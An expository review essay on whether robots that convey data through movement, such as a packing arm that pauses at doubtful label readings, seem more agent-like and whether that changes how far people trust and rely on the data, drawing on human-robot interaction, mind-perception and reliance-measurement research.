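# Does a robot that shows data through its movement change how far people trust the data, and does the answer carry over to AI systems?

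## What is perceived agency, and what would it mean for it to change trust in data?

Some robots show data through their own body or movement instead of on a screen, which is called an embodied display. For example, a robot arm that packs boxes beside a human worker might pause before picking up a box if its camera can't read the label clearly. The worker has to decide what the pause means about the contents. The label may be wrong, the box may be heavy, or a joint may be sticking and the pause means nothing. People tend to treat moving, responsive machines as agents, things that act by themselves, and this may change how far they believe what the machine reports. A similar question arises for AI systems such as language models, which have no body but can also seem like someone. There is little direct evidence in either case.

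There is some evidence on how people read a pause. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, showed 40 online participants a robot arm carrying a cup along one fixed path, fast or slow, with or without a stop on the way. The stop made the arm seem less confident and less competent. The researchers had also expected it to make the cup seem heavier, and it didn't; only speed changed the guesses about weight. Participants commented that the pausing arm looked as if it was planning, or was uncertain about something. So the worker's likeliest first thought is about the robot, and the box comes second. (Nobody in this experiment had to act on any data, so it can't show what the worker would do next.)

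Leaving the pause out doesn't solve the problem either. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot which always moves in the same way may look more certain than is justified. The paper uses the pause as one of five basic arm movements for expressing uncertainty.

### Three criteria of agency

Research on human-robot interaction often uses the word "agent" loosely. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, found at least 45 papers from ten years of a single conference that used the terms "social agency" or "social agent", often without defining them. To define agency more precisely, they adopted three criteria from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

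The first is interactivity, which means that the thing and its surroundings can act on each other. For example, the packing arm stops when a hand comes into its path. Autonomy means that it can change its state without a stimulus, as when the arm finishes one box and turns to the next with nobody pressing a button. Adaptability means that its interactions can change the rules by which it goes from one state to another. For example, an arm that a worker has corrected twice on some type of box slows down for that type from then on. Adaptability can be much easier to meet than it sounds. Jackson and Williams allow that, on one way of looking at it, a thermostat might qualify when someone sets it to a new temperature.

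They deliberately leave out intentions and goals because a user can't observe them. They also limit themselves to what an ordinary person could observe over a fairly short time, which is a slightly poor fit for adaptability. One pause suggests that the arm has responded to something, and since nobody told it to stop, it also looks autonomous. But a person would have to watch it handle many boxes to see whether it learns from its mistakes.

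Perceived agency is the extent to which a person sees a machine as acting by itself, responding to its surroundings and changing with experience, whether or not it does. An agency cue is any feature of the machine's behaviour, look or description that raises perceived agency.

Perceived agency can vary even when a robot's capabilities stay the same. In *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 76 people played a game in which a remote robot collected resources for them. Sometimes the robot announced what it would collect next, sometimes it proposed a switch and asked for a yes or a no, and sometimes it asked the player to choose. The robot could do the same things throughout, but how it talked about the next move and who decided it varied. On a seven-point scale of perceived autonomy, the robot averaged 4.9 when it announced its choice, 4.4 when it proposed a switch and 4.1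 when it asked the player to choose. These differences are modest, as the researchers acknowledge.

### An agent to its user, a program to its developer

The same robot arm can be an agent to the worker beside it but not to the engineer who wrote its software, because the two can see different things about it.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a feature of the system that someone has chosen to track, together with the values it can take. In their wine example, a taster tracks bouquet, colour and acidity, while a buyer tracks maker, vintage and price. Both lists describe the wine accurately, but the taster and the buyer couldn't do each other's jobs with their own lists.

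Agency works the same way on this account, so it makes no sense to ask whether something is an agent until the level is fixed. A rock observed for ten seconds from ten metres away isn't interactive. Over a long enough period it is, because it erodes, absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night. Software that learns looks interactive, autonomous and adaptable to a customer who sees only its exchanges with the world. A customer who also sees the code finds that the software follows fixed rules, so at that level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

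Jackson and Williams describe robots at two levels. The user's level covers behaviour, shape and voice, and the developer's level adds the mechanisms by which the robot perceives, stores knowledge and selects actions. When a robot appears to the user to learn, the developer sees a stored state changing under fixed rules (Jackson and Williams say the same of neural networks, which is more contestable). Their best example is SnackBot, which delivered snacks over several months. It steered itself, but a human operator picked its destinations, moved its head and mouth, and chose its lines from prepared scripts. SnackBot was an agent to the people ordering snacks but not to its developers.

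At the level in between, which they call the architecture level, people know what parts make up the system, including any human operator, but not how each part works. Participants in a robot experiment typically reach this level when the experimenter explains afterwards what was going on. A one-sentence explanation can therefore change how much agency people perceive, even though the robot's motion stays the same.

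Jackson and Williams propose that "perceived" agency is simply agency at the user's level. This suits questions about trust, since the worker's trust can only depend on what the worker sees or has heard. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter on Floridi's work, objects to using the underlying theory's three criteria to make moral agents out of computer systems. That objection has little bearing here, because a worker can trust a label reading without the arm being a moral agent. A more relevant worry is that the criteria are too broad. By Floridi and Sanders's own account, a swinging pendulum becomes adaptive once air resistance is considered, and interactive once someone also observes the whistling sound it makes, yet few people would feel that it was an agent. Something can meet all three criteria without striking people as an agent, and only that impression could plausibly affect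 trust.

### The other meaning of "agency"

Psychologists use "agency" to mean something else when they study mind perception, which is how people judge what has a mind and what kind of mind it has. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) is the standard reference. It reports 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, two at a time, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more.

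The ratings fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience covered eleven capacities, most strongly hunger, fear and pain, and accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency accounted for another 8% and covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. People tended to think that characters they rated higher on agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82), and they were more reluctant to harm characters they rated higher on experience (0.85).

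In the mind-perception literature, agency means thinking and planning, as distinct from experience, which means feeling. A robot vacuum cleaner that sets off by itself, backs away from chair legs and gradually learns the room does well on Jackson and Williams's criteria without seeming to have much of a mind. A chess program that does nothing until its opponent moves does poorly on those criteria but seems to think and plan. People grant machines this kind of agency fairly easily. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the usual finding that people credit machines with some agency, because computing and planning are what machines are for, but regard them as having no experience.

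Studies mix the two senses, sometimes within a paragraph. *Robots with Display Screens* introduces agency as one of the two dimensions of mind perception but, a few sentences later, describes it as the ability to interact, act autonomously and adapt. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* counts learning, planning and self-control as parts of agency, but learning isn't among the seven capacities in the 2007 survey and looks a lot like adaptability. The autonomy scale of Sousa Silva and colleagues has items on both planning and operating without human intervention. *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026) used two questionnaires with "agency" in their names, one pairing it with experience and the other with communality.

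If people trust a "high-agency" robot more, it may be because it moves by itself or because it seems clever. Those explanations lead to different predictions about an arm that pauses, because a pause can make the arm look more responsive to its surroundings but less able. It's worth checking what participants rated before applying one study's result to another.

### Trust in what?

In *Exploring Data Agency and Autonomous Agents as Embodied Data Visualizations*, Schömbs, Goncalves and Johal (2024) asked directly whether a robot's agency influences how far people trust data shown through its behaviour. The paper is a short proposal with no experiment. It usefully separates the effect the robot may have on how people see the data from the effect the data may have on how people see the robot. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues ran a pill-packing experiment on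 a related question: the role of embodiment and of how a robot shows its uncertainty.

The worker's trust could be in the data, the robot, or the display. Trusting the data means believing that this box holds what the arm's reading indicates. Trust in the robot is wider, and covers whether the camera works and whether the arm will drop things or hit someone. Trusting the display means believing that the arm's pauses track the camera's uncertainty. A worker can easily have one kind of trust without the others. For example, a worker may think highly of the camera and still not know whether a half-second pause was meant to show uncertainty or was just a stutter in the arm's movement.

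Trust in the robot and trust in the data can move in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that an arm that pauses will look less competent. But if it pauses only when a reading is doubtful, the readings it delivers without a pause deserve more trust than those of an arm that never pauses. A worker who understands this might therefore trust the robot less but trust those readings more. A questionnaire with a single item on "trust in the robot" would miss this difference.

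### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much robot research defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) traces this definition to Lee and See's work on automation. Later work splits trust into trust in performance (whether the robot is reliable and capable) and moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). Moral trust makes little sense for a bathroom scale but somewhat more for a machine that people take to be an agent, which is one reason to suspect that agency cues could affect trust.

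Reliance is what a person does with a source's output. The worker accepts the reading and packs the box, or opens it to check. Trust and reliance often go together, but a worker with two hundred boxes to get through may rely on an arm without trusting it much. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire at the end of a session, but Rezaei Khavas notes that people may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, and may report more trust than they would act on with something at stake. Measuring behaviour avoids these problems, but the researcher then has to decide which behaviour counts as trusting.

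Trust and reliance should be calibrated, meaning that they match how reliable the source is, so more of either is not good in itself. People over-rely on a source when they accept outputs that are wrong or that they should have checked, and under-rely on it when they reject good ones.

Reliance is hard to measure when people already agree with the advice. If the worker correctly thinks a box holds gloves, and the arm's reading is also gloves, we can't tell whether the worker relied on the arm. Researchers therefore usually have people answer alone, then answer again after seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this procedure. One simple measure is how often people change their answer to match the advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible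 AI* (2025) lists as the "switch fraction". However, this measure counts switches to bad advice the same as switches to good advice.

The measure that has become more or less standard, in use in about ten of the 22 studies, is a pair of fractions. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets them out, they cover only cases where the person and the system disagree at first and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
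- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who never does scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both, and no trust questionnaire can measure that ability. Raees and Papangelis repeatedly make this point, noting that people can express high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

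### A shift in reliance, and moderation

"Agency changes trust in data" could mean two different things. The following example uses invented numbers to show the difference.

The arm handles 200 boxes. It moves smoothly for 100 of them (high confidence) and pauses for the other 100 (low confidence). It reads the label correctly for 80 of the smooth boxes and 40 of the paused ones. The worker either accepts a reading or opens the box, and can judge the reading only by whether the arm paused. Now someone makes the camera head turn to follow the worker's hands between boxes, an agency cue that has no bearing on the labels. The table shows the worker's behaviour without the cue and two ways the cue might change it.

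| | Smooth boxes accepted | Paused boxes accepted | Difference | Boxes opened | Wrong readings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Cue, general shift | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| Cue, flattening | 65 | 55 | 10 | 80 | 46 |

In the second row the worker accepts ten more boxes of each kind, so the cue has raised reliance without changing how much difference the arm's confidence makes. In the third row the worker pays only about half as much attention to the pause. Only the third row shows moderation, because a moderator is a variable that changes the strength of the relation between two others, here between how reliable a reading is and how much the worker relies on it.

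Written as an equation, with R = 1 for smooth boxes and 0 for paused ones, and A = 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, the shift is

accepted = 40 + 40R + 10A

and the flattening is

accepted = 40 + 40R + 15A − 30RA.

The last term represents the moderation. It is the only term that includes both reliability and the cue, and it is zero in the first equation.

Both the shift and the flattening can do harm, in different ways. The shift spares the worker 20 openings but lets through 8 more wrong readings. That is a good trade if accepting a wrong reading is less bad than opening two and a half boxes, and a worker who used to check far too much is then better off. It is a terrible trade if the boxes hold medicine. The flattening saves no work. The worker still opens 80 boxes but accepts 6 more wrong readings.

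The worker makes no first guess in this example, so the nearest equivalents to the pair of fractions are the share of right readings accepted and the share of wrong ones opened. These shares distinguish the shift from the flattening. Without the cue, they are 67% and 50%. The shift raises the first to 77% and lowers the second to 40%, while the flattening lowers both, to 62% and 43%. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies such measures to advice from language models, adds a ratio, the rate of relying on right advice divided by the rate of relying on wrong advice. For the boxes, this ratio is 1.33 without the cue, 1.28 under the shift and 1.07 under the flattening. A ratio of 1 would mean that the worker can't tell right readings from wrong ones at all.

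In real data, a plain shift will look like flattening if the worker already accepts 95 of the smooth boxes, because there is no room for ten more. Averages are even more misleading. The worker accepts 120 boxes both without the cue and with the flattening, so an experimenter who compares only the totals will report that the cue had no effect. The total would also be 120 if the cue made the worker watch the arm more closely and accept 90 smooth boxes and 30 paused ones. This is also moderation, but in the helpful direction, since the number of wrong readings accepted would fall from 40 to 36.

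## How can a robot's motion carry data, and when does the motion make it seem like an agent?

The packing arm's pause shows only two values, but movement can carry much more. To show data through movement, a designer picks a feature of the movement, such as where the robot stops or how long it waits, and a rule that turns each number into a value of that feature. The viewer has to infer the number from the movement, often without knowing the rule.

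### Turning a number into a movement

Suppose the arm's software assigns each label reading a confidence, c, between 0 and 1, and the designer wants the worker to see it. For each of five features of movement, the table gives an invented rule for showing c and describes what the worker would see for a reading with fairly high confidence and for one that is as likely to be wrong as right.

| Feature | Rule | c = 0.8 | c = 0.5 | What else could cause it |
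|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Stop 50c cm along a printed scale | 40 cm | 25 cm | Poor calibration |
| Delay | Wait 2(1 − c) seconds before moving | 0.4 s | 1 s | Slow software |
| Speed | Move at 20 + 40c cm per second | 52 cm/s | 40 cm/s | A heavy box |
| Path | Swerve 10(1 − c) cm off the straight line | 2 cm | 5 cm | An obstacle |
| Smoothness | Stop briefly 10(1 − c) times on the way | 2 stops | 5 stops | A sticking joint |

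Position is the easiest to read back. The worker sees 40 cm on the scale and divides by 50. If the arm stops 1 cm off, the estimate is wrong by only 0.02, and the worker can look again for as long as the arm stays still. In experiments with printed charts in the 1980s, William Cleveland and Robert McGill found that people judge values most accurately from positions along a common scale.

The worker has no scale to measure a delay against, and the delay is over by the time they have judged it. Other causes can also lengthen the delay. If the software takes 0.3 seconds longer than usual to process an image, a reading with a confidence of 0.8 comes with a wait of 0.7 seconds, and a worker who applies the rule perfectly will think the confidence is 0.65.

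Speed has the same problem, and viewers already have their own idea of what it means. In Zhou and colleagues' cup-carrying experiment, the arm's speed changed people's guesses about weight, so a worker who sees the arm slow down may conclude that the box is heavy. A swerve is easy to see, but robots also swerve to avoid things. Smoothness is more precise than it sounds because viewers can count short stops, but an arm that jerks five times on the way mostly looks broken.

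So position suits exact numbers, and the other features are probably better for a few coarse levels.

### Displays made of robots and motors

The clearest example of position as data is the set of wheeled tabletop robots described in *Zooids* (Le Goc, Kim and colleagues, 2016). Each robot is 2.6 cm across, weighs about 12 grams and costs about $50. In one demonstration, the robots form a line chart of how busy a computer's processor is. The axes are printed on a sheet of paper underneath, and the line shifts left as new data arrives. Two more robots at the bottom act as the ends of a slider, and dragging one extends the chart over a longer period. In another demonstration, each robot is one point in a scatterplot. A user can pick up a robot and put it down in a second scatterplot to see the same data point's values on other variables.

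The projector tracks the robots to within just over a millimetre, but a robot stops once it is within 1 cm of its target. On a 50 cm axis running from 0 to 100%, one centimetre is two percentage points, and the robot's body covers about five points. A viewer can therefore see that the processor is at roughly 40%, but not that it is at 41.3%.

The robots' routes carry no data. A robot turns to face its target, speeds up to about 44 cm per second, steers around other robots and slows down for the last 5 cm. The software can also choose which robot goes to which place to keep the trips short. Swapping robots this way is harmless if they are only forming a circle, but Le Goc and colleagues warn that it can mislead people when each robot stands for a particular data point. In a scatterplot of countries, a viewer following the robot for France might see it drive to Spain's position and conclude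 that something had happened to France. The viewer has to know that only the robot's final position represents data, which isn't obvious from watching.

Le Goc and colleagues left user studies for later, so their demonstrations don't show how accurately people read such a chart. Some of the same researchers later mapped out the possible designs for such displays in *Dynamic Composite Data Physicalization Using Wheeled Micro-Robots* (Le Goc, Perin and colleagues, 2019).

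Motorised physical bar charts avoid the problem of routes. Each bar has its own motor and can only go up or down, so all of its movement is along the scale. Both kinds of display are data physicalizations, physical objects whose shape, material or movement encodes data. Most physicalizations don't move. *Data to Physicalization* (Djavaherpour, Samavati and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 137 of them and found only 47 that needed power to show their data. Moving displays generally need a motor or other actuator for each data point, which makes it hard to add data. Changing a one-year bar chart from monthly to daily data, for example, would raise the number of motors from 12 to 365.

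The two kinds of display may also differ in how alive they look. Kim and Follmer (2017) remark in *UbiSwarm* that people don't see the moving parts of such a surface as separate entities, because they all sit in one base. Ten loose robots, however, could each seem to have their own intentions. This is plausible, but Kim and Follmer didn't test it.

The researchers tested whether a group of robots can communicate through its movement, without forming a chart or a picture. They imagined uses such as robots that slowly circle a mug while the tea steeps and scatter when it is ready. They filmed ten small robots gathering, spreading out, moving at random, circling in either direction, or travelling together forwards or backwards. The robots moved at about 9 or 16 cm per second, either smoothly or with a jitter, in which they stopped for 150 milliseconds in every 400. The jittering robots stopped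 either in unison or each at its own times. Each participant watched and rated one of the 42 resulting videos, and the analysis used ratings from 962 people.

Viewers gave spreading out an average urgency rating of 4.9 on a nine-point scale, and circling anticlockwise 3.0. When the robots spread out, 70% of viewers said they would attend to them instead of dismissing them, compared with 38% when the robots circled anticlockwise. Speed had a smaller effect, with urgency rising from 3.6 to 4.1 when the robots moved at 16 cm per second instead of 9.

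That is a small effect for nearly doubling the speed, which suggests that speed is a poor way to show numbers to someone who sees the display once. But no participant saw both speeds. A worker who watches the same arm all day can compare each movement with hundreds of earlier ones, and could probably learn to tell fast from slow quite well. The movements in the study also carried no data. Participants only gave their impression of a movement, so the experiment can't show whether they would have read a value from it correctly.

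### What people read in a hesitation

When two people reach for the same thing, one often starts, stops and draws back a little. Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) tested whether people would recognise this hesitation in a robot in *Did you see it hesitate?* They recorded people's arm movements during reaching tasks, picked out movements with and without hesitation, and reproduced both kinds on a robot arm. In a survey, 86 people watched recordings of the human and robot movements and scored whether they saw a hesitation. The viewers could recognise hesitations in the robot as well as in the person.

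Copying recorded movements is of limited use to a robot that has to react on the spot. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, therefore worked out the pattern of acceleration in human hesitations, so that a robot could generate a new one when it was about to collide with someone's hand. People recognised these hesitations too, both on video and while working beside the robot. But compared with an ordinary industrial robot's abrupt stop, the hesitations made no significant difference to what people thought of the robot or how well they worked with it.

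Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) describe a later version that negotiates by hesitating. If the person's hand keeps coming, the robot can give way, and if the hand draws back, the robot can go ahead. Moon reported in *Negotiating with robots* (2017) that this kind of exchange resolved conflicts faster and led to a significantly better result on the shared task. One possible reason the later version did better than the earlier one is that it responded to what the person did, whereas the earlier one only made a gesture. This is a guess, because the two projects also differed in other ways.

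These hesitations are about who goes first, whereas the packing arm has to show that it may have misread something. *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It* (Hough and Schlangen, 2017) comes closer to that problem. It starts from the idea of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation make sure that they have understood each other. A listener might nod, or frown and wait. A simple robot that takes spoken instructions and moves objects has no face, but it can vary when it sets off and how fast it goes.

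Hough and Schlangen's model ties when a robot starts moving, and how fast it moves, to its confidence that it has understood the speaker. A confident robot starts early and moves quickly, while an unsure one waits longer and moves more slowly, which gives the speaker time to correct it. *A Model of Continuous Intention Grounding for HRI* sets this out formally. The model tracks what the user wants and what the robot intends at the same time, and it includes a function for the strength of evidence, meaning how clearly someone's actions show their current intention. For example, a hand hovering between two blocks is weak evidence of which one it will pick up, while a hand closing on one of them is strong evidence.

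Hough and Schlangen tested two versions of the robot, one of which expressed its uncertainty more. People who watched recorded interactions could infer how well either version had understood, and they could also tell how uncertain the more expressive version was.

So people can read confidence from timing, at least roughly. But someone who has just asked for the red block knows the right answer, and can use the delay to say no if the robot creeps towards the blue one. The worker at the packing bench doesn't know what is in the box and can't correct the arm. The worker can only use the delay to decide how far to believe the reading, and observers who recognise uncertainty haven't yet made that decision.

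A robot's motion can also suggest an internal state that the robot doesn't have. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers’ perceptions*, 167 people watched online as a robot practised a task, and imagined they had taught it. The robot's gaze, arm speed and pauses all affected how confident it seemed. A designer could add the same pauses to a robot whose software had no measure of confidence.

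### Why moving shapes look alive

In every one of these experiments, people readily described a machine as hesitant, unsure or confident. They do the same with things much simpler than robots. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap for a door. Asked to write down what happened, all but one described the shapes as living things, usually as people. In the typical account, the large triangle bullies the other two shapes. None of the shapes has a face or limbs, so these impressions could only have come from the movement.

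The film has too much going on, including fights and a chase, to show which features of the movement matter. Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman used a much simpler display in *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object* (2000). One small shape crossed an empty background in a straight line, then changed direction and sometimes speed. People rated it as more alive the more sharply it turned and the more it sped up. A rectangle also looked more alive if it pointed the way it was going. Nothing on the screen could have pushed the shape, so the change in motion seemed to come from the shape itself.

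An object can also seem like an agent because of the way it faces. In *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010), Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl showed people arrow-like shapes that wandered at random while always pointing at one particular disc. Viewers strongly felt that the shapes were chasing the disc, though they weren't getting any closer to it. A camera head that turns to follow a worker's hands is similar, because it also keeps pointing at its target.

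Showing data through a robot's speed, delay or path may also make the robot seem more like an agent, whether or not the designer wants that. The worker is supposed to notice the arm slow down or swerve for no visible reason, because the reason is a number inside the software. But a change of speed or direction for no visible reason also makes a dot on a screen look alive. Showing data through position has less of this effect, because a bar that rises to a new height moves by itself only briefly and then stays still.

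The swarm experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect in real robots. Kim and Follmer also had people rate how animate the ten robots seemed, on a nine-point scale:

| Movement | Average animacy |
|---|---|
| Gathering | 5.2 |
| Spreading out | 5.1 |
| Random | 4.8 |
| Circling clockwise | 4.7 |
| Circling anticlockwise | 4.4 |
| Fast, all behaviours | 5.0 |
| Slow, all behaviours | 4.7 |
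| Smooth, all behaviours | 4.9 |
| Jittering at separate times | 4.9 |
| Jittering in unison | 4.6 |

These differences are small and near the middle of the scale, so they don't show that people saw the robots as vividly alive. The robots seemed most animate when they converged on a point or fled from it. Random movement was rated lower, so being unpredictable isn't enough. Jitter lowered the rating only when all the robots stopped together. Perhaps stopping at the same instant made the ten robots look centrally controlled, as they largely were, since a central computer sent them their commands.

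Viewers rated circling in either direction low on animacy and urgency, but rated it the most practical of the movements. Kim and Follmer suggest using circles for timers and progress bars. Steady, repetitive motion seems a sensible choice for a designer who wants people to see a display as an instrument.

### Robots without faces or limbs

Larger robots with no human features can make a stronger impression when they share a space with someone. For the master's thesis *From Contact to Communication*, Kaminskaia (2025) built a plain cube on a platform that could tilt, shift and drive in any direction. In the first part of the study, the cube nudged a participant's arm to get past it, gently at first and then more insistently. In the second, participants watched its gestures one at a time and said what they thought each meant.

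People credited the cube with agency and autonomy but had much more trouble understanding what it meant. Its gestures were ambiguous when shown alone, and mostly became clear from the situation. For example, a push against an arm that is blocking the way is a request to move, but without the obstacle it could mean almost anything. Kaminskaia describes earlier work with a robotic footstool that conveyed its purpose through movement alone, though people presumably found it easier to understand because they know what a footstool is for.

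It seems, then, that movement can make people see a robot as an agent without helping them understand what it is trying to convey, which should worry designers of embodied displays. A worker who has had no instruction might quickly feel that the packing arm is being careful about something, without knowing that the length of its pause indicates the quality of the label reading.

Movement doesn't always produce the impression, either. Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues (2025), in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, used a measure that doesn't depend on asking people what they think. When people deliberately cause something, such as a tone by pressing a key, they tend to judge the gap between action and result as shorter than it was. Psychologists call this temporal binding and use it as a sign that someone has a sense of agency over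 the result. In two experiments with a simple toy robot that doesn't look human, observing the robot's actions induced this sense of agency in participants if they saw it as a social actor, but not if they saw it as an object. How a person regards the robot beforehand may therefore matter as much as how it moves. (A sense of agency is the feeling of causing something, so it isn't the same as judging that the robot acts by itself, and the result is only indirect evidence about perceived agency.)

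### Measuring perceived agency

For years, many studies of how people see robots relied on a questionnaire by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues. It covers five concepts: anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. People rate a robot on scales between opposite words, such as unfriendly and friendly. Kim and Follmer took their animacy ratings from this questionnaire. They left out perceived intelligence because their robots hardly interacted with anyone, and anthropomorphism because the robots' shape never changed.

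None of the five scales measures perceived agency. Someone can like a robot and find it safe while thinking that a technician in the next room is steering it. Animacy comes closest, but people can see a flag in the wind as lively without thinking it has plans. More recent scales directly measure whether people think a robot has goals, makes choices or is controlled from outside.

J. Gregory Trafton and colleagues published one such scale in *The Perception of Agency* (2024). They hold that people perceive agency in something when its actions seem to come more from its own thoughts and feelings than from its surroundings. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) lists 14 items, one of which (whether the thing has a face) only checks that people are paying attention. The rest include whether it acts with purpose, can create new goals, can adapt to different situations and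 treats others as if they had a mind. For two items, people imagine the robot acting in a local theatre production, or planning, cooking and hosting a dinner party for their friends, and say how well it would do.

Those two items measure how versatile a thing seems, so a packing arm will score very low on them however well it handles boxes. The definition also doesn't quite fit embodied displays. An arm that pauses at a smudged label is responding to its surroundings, which counts towards agency on Jackson and Williams's criteria. The pause counts on Trafton and colleagues' definition only if the viewer thinks the arm is deciding what to do. If the viewer thinks the smudge simply triggers a stop, the pause may make the arm seem less like an agent.

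The Robot Autonomy Perception Scale, which Sousa Silva and colleagues used in their resource-collecting game, is narrower. It has 15 items, three each for sensing, planning, acting, pursuing goals and operating without outside control. People rate how much they agree with statements such as that the robot can detect variations in its surroundings or that it makes its own choices. No item is about learning, so the scale mostly leaves out adaptability.

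Sousa Silva and colleagues found that people rated the robot higher on planning, acting and freedom from control when it announced its decisions instead of asking. Ratings of its sensing and goals didn't change. A single question about the robot's autonomy would have missed this difference. The researchers had expected the goal ratings to change too, and they suspect that those items may need more work.

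The same experiment also tested delay. Messages between the player and the robot took 0, 5 or 10 seconds to arrive, and perceived autonomy averaged 4.5, 4.6 and 4.3 out of 7, respectively. The data were about 1.3 times as likely if delay had no effect as if it had one, which is too weak to settle whether delay matters. The robot was also distant, so a slow connection was an obvious explanation for the delays. People may read more into a pause by an arm half a metre away, because a slow connection would not explain it.

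Trafton and colleagues' scale meets all 13 of the database's guidelines for developing a scale, including tests of reliability and validity. Sousa Silva and colleagues call the validation of their own scale preliminary. People's answers to its 15 items were highly consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum), but the researchers have yet to test whether its five parts are distinct.

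For a study of trust in data, either scale would be better than asking whether people liked the robot. An experimenter could use it to check that a turning camera head raised perceived agency before concluding that perceived agency changed how many readings people accept.

### When data and agent are the same thing

Schömbs, Goncalves and Johal coined the term Data-Agent Interplay for the ways that showing data through an agent's behaviour changes how people perceive both the data and the agent. A careful-looking arm may make its readings seem well checked. When the labels are badly printed, the arm pauses more often and may look timid, although the arm itself has not changed.

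The term is meant for cases where the agent's own behaviour displays the data, so a robot that stands next to a screen and explains a chart doesn't count. The agent needn't be a robot, and Schömbs and colleagues mention virtual avatars as another possibility.

Data Agency is when people come to see the display itself as an agent. This can happen without a robot in the ordinary sense, if a chart becomes so interactive, autonomous and adaptable that it no longer seems like a chart. The Zooids line chart has some of these qualities. It moves by itself when new data comes in and responds when someone drags the slider, but it doesn't learn. A version that learned which hours of data its owner usually looked at, and displayed them each morning, would meet all three criteria, at least to a person who couldn't see the code.

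It is an open question whether anyone would then feel that the chart was an agent. Schömbs and colleagues raise this question and one about trust in the data, but they tested neither.

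## Why might seeming like an agent make a machine's data more believable, or less?

A camera head that follows the worker's hands may make the packing arm seem more like an agent, but it doesn't make the arm better at reading labels. Psychologists and communication researchers have offered several reasons why a worker might believe such a machine more, less, or about the same. Most were thinking of computers, cars or sales agents, so applying their arguments to data shown through movement takes some guesswork.

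### Social rules

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues developed the theory that "computers are social actors", which holds that people apply social rules to computers even though they know that computers don't warrant it. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call these responses mindless because a few social cues trigger habits that people learned with other people and now apply without considering whether they fit. They reject anthropomorphism as an explanation, so on their view the worker can respond socially to the arm without believing that it has a mind.

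Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, applied the theory to information. They had 56 students rank twelve items by their importance for survival in a desert, exchange information with a computer, and then rank the items again. They told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students rated the computer's information more highly and moved closer to its ranking, although every student saw identical information. Telling students only that they and the computer both belonged to the "blue team" made no difference.

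The theory therefore covers trust in the data as well as trust in the source. It suggests that a sense of being on the same side would shift trust in good and bad readings alike. The experiment couldn't test this because the computer derived its ranking from the student's own (it put the student's second item fifth, for example), so students had no good and bad advice to tell apart. The researchers also varied the students' relationship with the computer, not how much like an agent it seemed.

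Social rules can also make a machine's data less believable. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), an early experiment on the theory, found that people apply to computers the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. A worker might take the arm's brisk movement as the arm vouching for its own reading, and find it less convincing than the same confidence shown by a separate device.

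In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) think the strongest cues are a face, a gaze, a gesture, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape, each of which can produce a social response on its own. They consider motion a weaker cue that has strong effects only when it shows a purpose or follows a social custom. They give the example of a wheeled robot that gave way to people in a hallway and had more social presence than one that didn't. By this reasoning, a camera head that follows the worker's hands should produce a stronger social response than a pause, because following the hands is close to a gaze.

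If the response really is mindless, explaining the machine shouldn't remove it. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) predicts this for language models. Macrine argues that people react to fluent, responsive communication whatever they believe about the system producing it, because throughout human evolution only living things communicated that way. If the same is true of the arm, a worker who learns that the head has no connection to the label software would still accept more readings. But Macrine's argument is about sustained conversation, and a turning head is a much weaker signal.

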